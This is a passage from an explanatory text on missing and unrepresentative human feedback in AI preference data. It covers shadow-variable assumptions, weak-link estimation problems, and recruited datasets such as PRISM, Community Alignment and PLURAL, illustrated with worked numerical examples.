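The *exclusion assumption* is that the shadow variable may affect recording only through the judgement itself. It would fail if the product displayed a warning on failed responses and invited users to report problems. But it can fail even when users know nothing about the check. If passed responses tend to be warmer in tone, and warmth makes satisfied users more likely to click, then π₁ is higher for passed responses. The company could solve the equations separately for warm and plain responses, but only if it recognises that tone might matter.

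The estimate is sensitive to such failures. Suppose satisfied users are a quarter less likely to click after a failed response than after a passed one, perhaps because errors make them less pleased. The same 320 clicks would then imply 71% satisfaction rather than 60%. If those users are instead a quarter more likely to click, the estimate falls to 54%. All these assumptions about clicking fit the counts exactly.

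Chen and colleagues' test for a valid shadow variable partly carries over to random incentives. If the automatic check affects clicking only through satisfaction, then among people who click thumbs-up, the share whose response passed should be the same with and without payment. Suppose instead that the check also affects clicking directly, so that satisfied users click on 2% of passed responses and 3% of failed ones. If 8,000 satisfied users received passed responses and 4,000 received failed ones, 57% of thumbs-up clicks are on passed responses. A payment that adds ten percentage points to both rates raises that share to 65%, so the test detects the problem. A payment that doubles both rates leaves the share at 57%, so the test misses it. Chen and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not occur.

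### When the shadow variable is weak

Most earlier work treated the link between a shadow variable and the missing judgement as either present or absent. Bücker studies what happens as the link weakens. In theory, the data still determine the answer as long as any link remains, but the amount of data needed to find it grows without limit.

The automatic check shows why. Suppose the true satisfaction rate and propensities are the same as before, but 62% of passed responses satisfy users compared with 58% of failed ones, instead of 80% and 40%. The expected counts are 124 approvals and 38 disapprovals for passed responses, and 116 and 42 for failed ones. Solving the equations still gives 60%. But the two equations are now nearly the same, so small accidents matter enormously:

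| Approvals of passed responses | Estimate with the strong check | Estimate with the weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Six fewer than expected | 61% | 85% |
| As expected | 60% | 60% |
| Six more than expected | 59% | 47% |

Chance alone would often change the number of approvals by more than six. For one estimator designed to avoid very large weights, Bücker proves that the standard error is inversely proportional to the strength of the link. A check with a tenth of the correlation therefore needs about a hundred times as many responses to reach the same precision.

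The usual confidence intervals can hide the problem. In Bücker's simulations, which used a continuous outcome, a valid 95% confidence set for the effect of the outcome on recording was bounded on both sides in 89% of samples of 8,000 when the correlation was 0.5, but in only 7% when it was 0.05. The other sets were unbounded on at least one side, correctly indicating that the data could not settle the question. Ordinary intervals were always finite, but at the weaker correlation they contained the true value only about 90% of the time. Two-valued judgements such as thumbs up or down are a relatively benign case because the weights cannot grow without limit, so an analyst who uses a valid method will at least see when the result is inconclusive.

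The bank's lending records provide an example of a weak shadow variable. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the current address because it hardly affected acceptance, but it also hardly predicted default. The analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for good risks as for bad risks, but the range compatible with the data ran from about 1.6 to 630,000. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked. Bücker proves that when an institution selects cases using a score built to predict the outcome, a characteristic that improves the score's predictions cannot also satisfy the exclusion assumption.

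Users do not click according to such a score, so the proof doesn't rule out shadow variables for volunteered ratings. But a company would create the bank's problem if it showed the rating buttons only when a model predicted that the user was unhappy. The features that best predicted satisfaction would then also determine which judgements the company could record.

### Preference datasets recruited for breadth

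Every method described so far starts with the users of one product. Researchers can instead recruit people directly, which brings in some who would never leave a rating.

PRISM, which supplied the ratings for the earlier experiment on choosing raters, was the most ambitious such dataset when its creators released it in 2024. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes how they recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Two samples of about 300 people were meant to match the British and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with more active workers on Prolific would not dominate.

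Participants described their background and values, then held about six conversations each: two on any topic, two on their values and two on controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a sliding scale. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models. The researchers treat the absent ratings as missing at random, which is reasonable because participants did not choose which models answered.

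In the 8,011 conversations, both topics and preferences varied between groups. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which model was best. Differences in topic do not explain all of the variation in preferences, because people also disagreed when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

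Community Alignment, the dataset mentioned earlier for its unequal contributions, is much larger than PRISM. A team at Meta collected it in 2025. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, its annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 rated exchanges, almost all in English. For 2,582 of the prompts in Community Alignment, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly instead of inferring it from similar conversations.

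The team also commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that the researchers had written to express different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone coping with a loss. On these requests, people within each country disagreed substantially, but differences between countries were small. A developer who added a few people from each of many countries could therefore miss most of the disagreement.

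### Preferences for answers nobody was shown

The survey also showed that some preferences would be missing even if everyone responded, because models often don't offer the answers people want. The team gave the same requests to 21 language models and found that their English answers matched the values of only 41% of the American participants. When a model wrote four answers to one request, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasising security over self-expression. Someone who wants a religious reply but sees four secular ones will pick a secular one, and the dataset will record a preference among secular replies.

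To address this, the team asks one model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In a training experiment, a small model trained on ordinary answers to favour traditional values expressed them no better than the original model, winning 49% of comparisons. After training on the more varied answers, it won 81%. Another language model, rather than people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make such preferences learnable but does not measure how many people hold them.

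### Which gaps recruitment closes

Researchers can recruit people who are missing from a product's log, and most of those who start will judge everything they see because they are paid to. Recruitment also gives researchers background information on each person, which they can use to weight the results to match whichever target population they choose. But people can still decline the invitation, and some are unable to accept it.

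The Community Alignment team wanted annotators who resembled the users of generative AI in each country. Its vendor could usually invite a suitable mix of people, but the mix that took part was different. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, and in India 69% of participants were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many of their contributions were late or incomplete. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor had to check written explanations.

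The team ran a second round of recruitment and then selected a sample of 2,215 people that roughly matches the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. This corrects the imbalance if participants in each group have the same preferences as non-participants in that group. An older person who gave up on the software may well want simpler answers than one who mastered it, and matching on age would not correct for that.

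In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) try to avoid recruiting annotators by starting from a survey that asked 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly face to face, about what they value. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents from 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons, each with a request, an answer the respondent would be expected to prefer and one they would not. Models trained on one country's data came closer to that country's values on a separate measure, and participants in India, Brazil and Japan judged the models' answers more typical of their own country.

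The dataset can represent people who have never used a chatbot, but none of its respondents judged any of the answers. Instead, a language model used their views on subjects such as obedience in children to predict which advice they would prefer. Agarwal and colleagues checked that the comparisons preserve differences between countries and between people, but this does not show that respondents would have chosen the answers attributed to them.

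Paid judging also differs from real use. Someone planning a funeral may want something different from someone paid £9 an hour to discuss values. PRISM limited the models' answers to about 50 words, so we can learn little from it about who likes long answers. Its rankings also differed from those of Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. OpenAI's GPT models did worse in PRISM, and some open models did much better. The researchers suggest that the topics, the participants and their incentives may have contributed, but the comparison cannot separate these causes.

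A company could close part of this gap by inviting a random sample of its users to judge recent answers to real questions they had asked. It would then know how many people refused. The sample would still leave out former users and people who had never tried the product. The company would have to contact former users separately, and it could reach people who had never tried the product only through a survey of the wider population.
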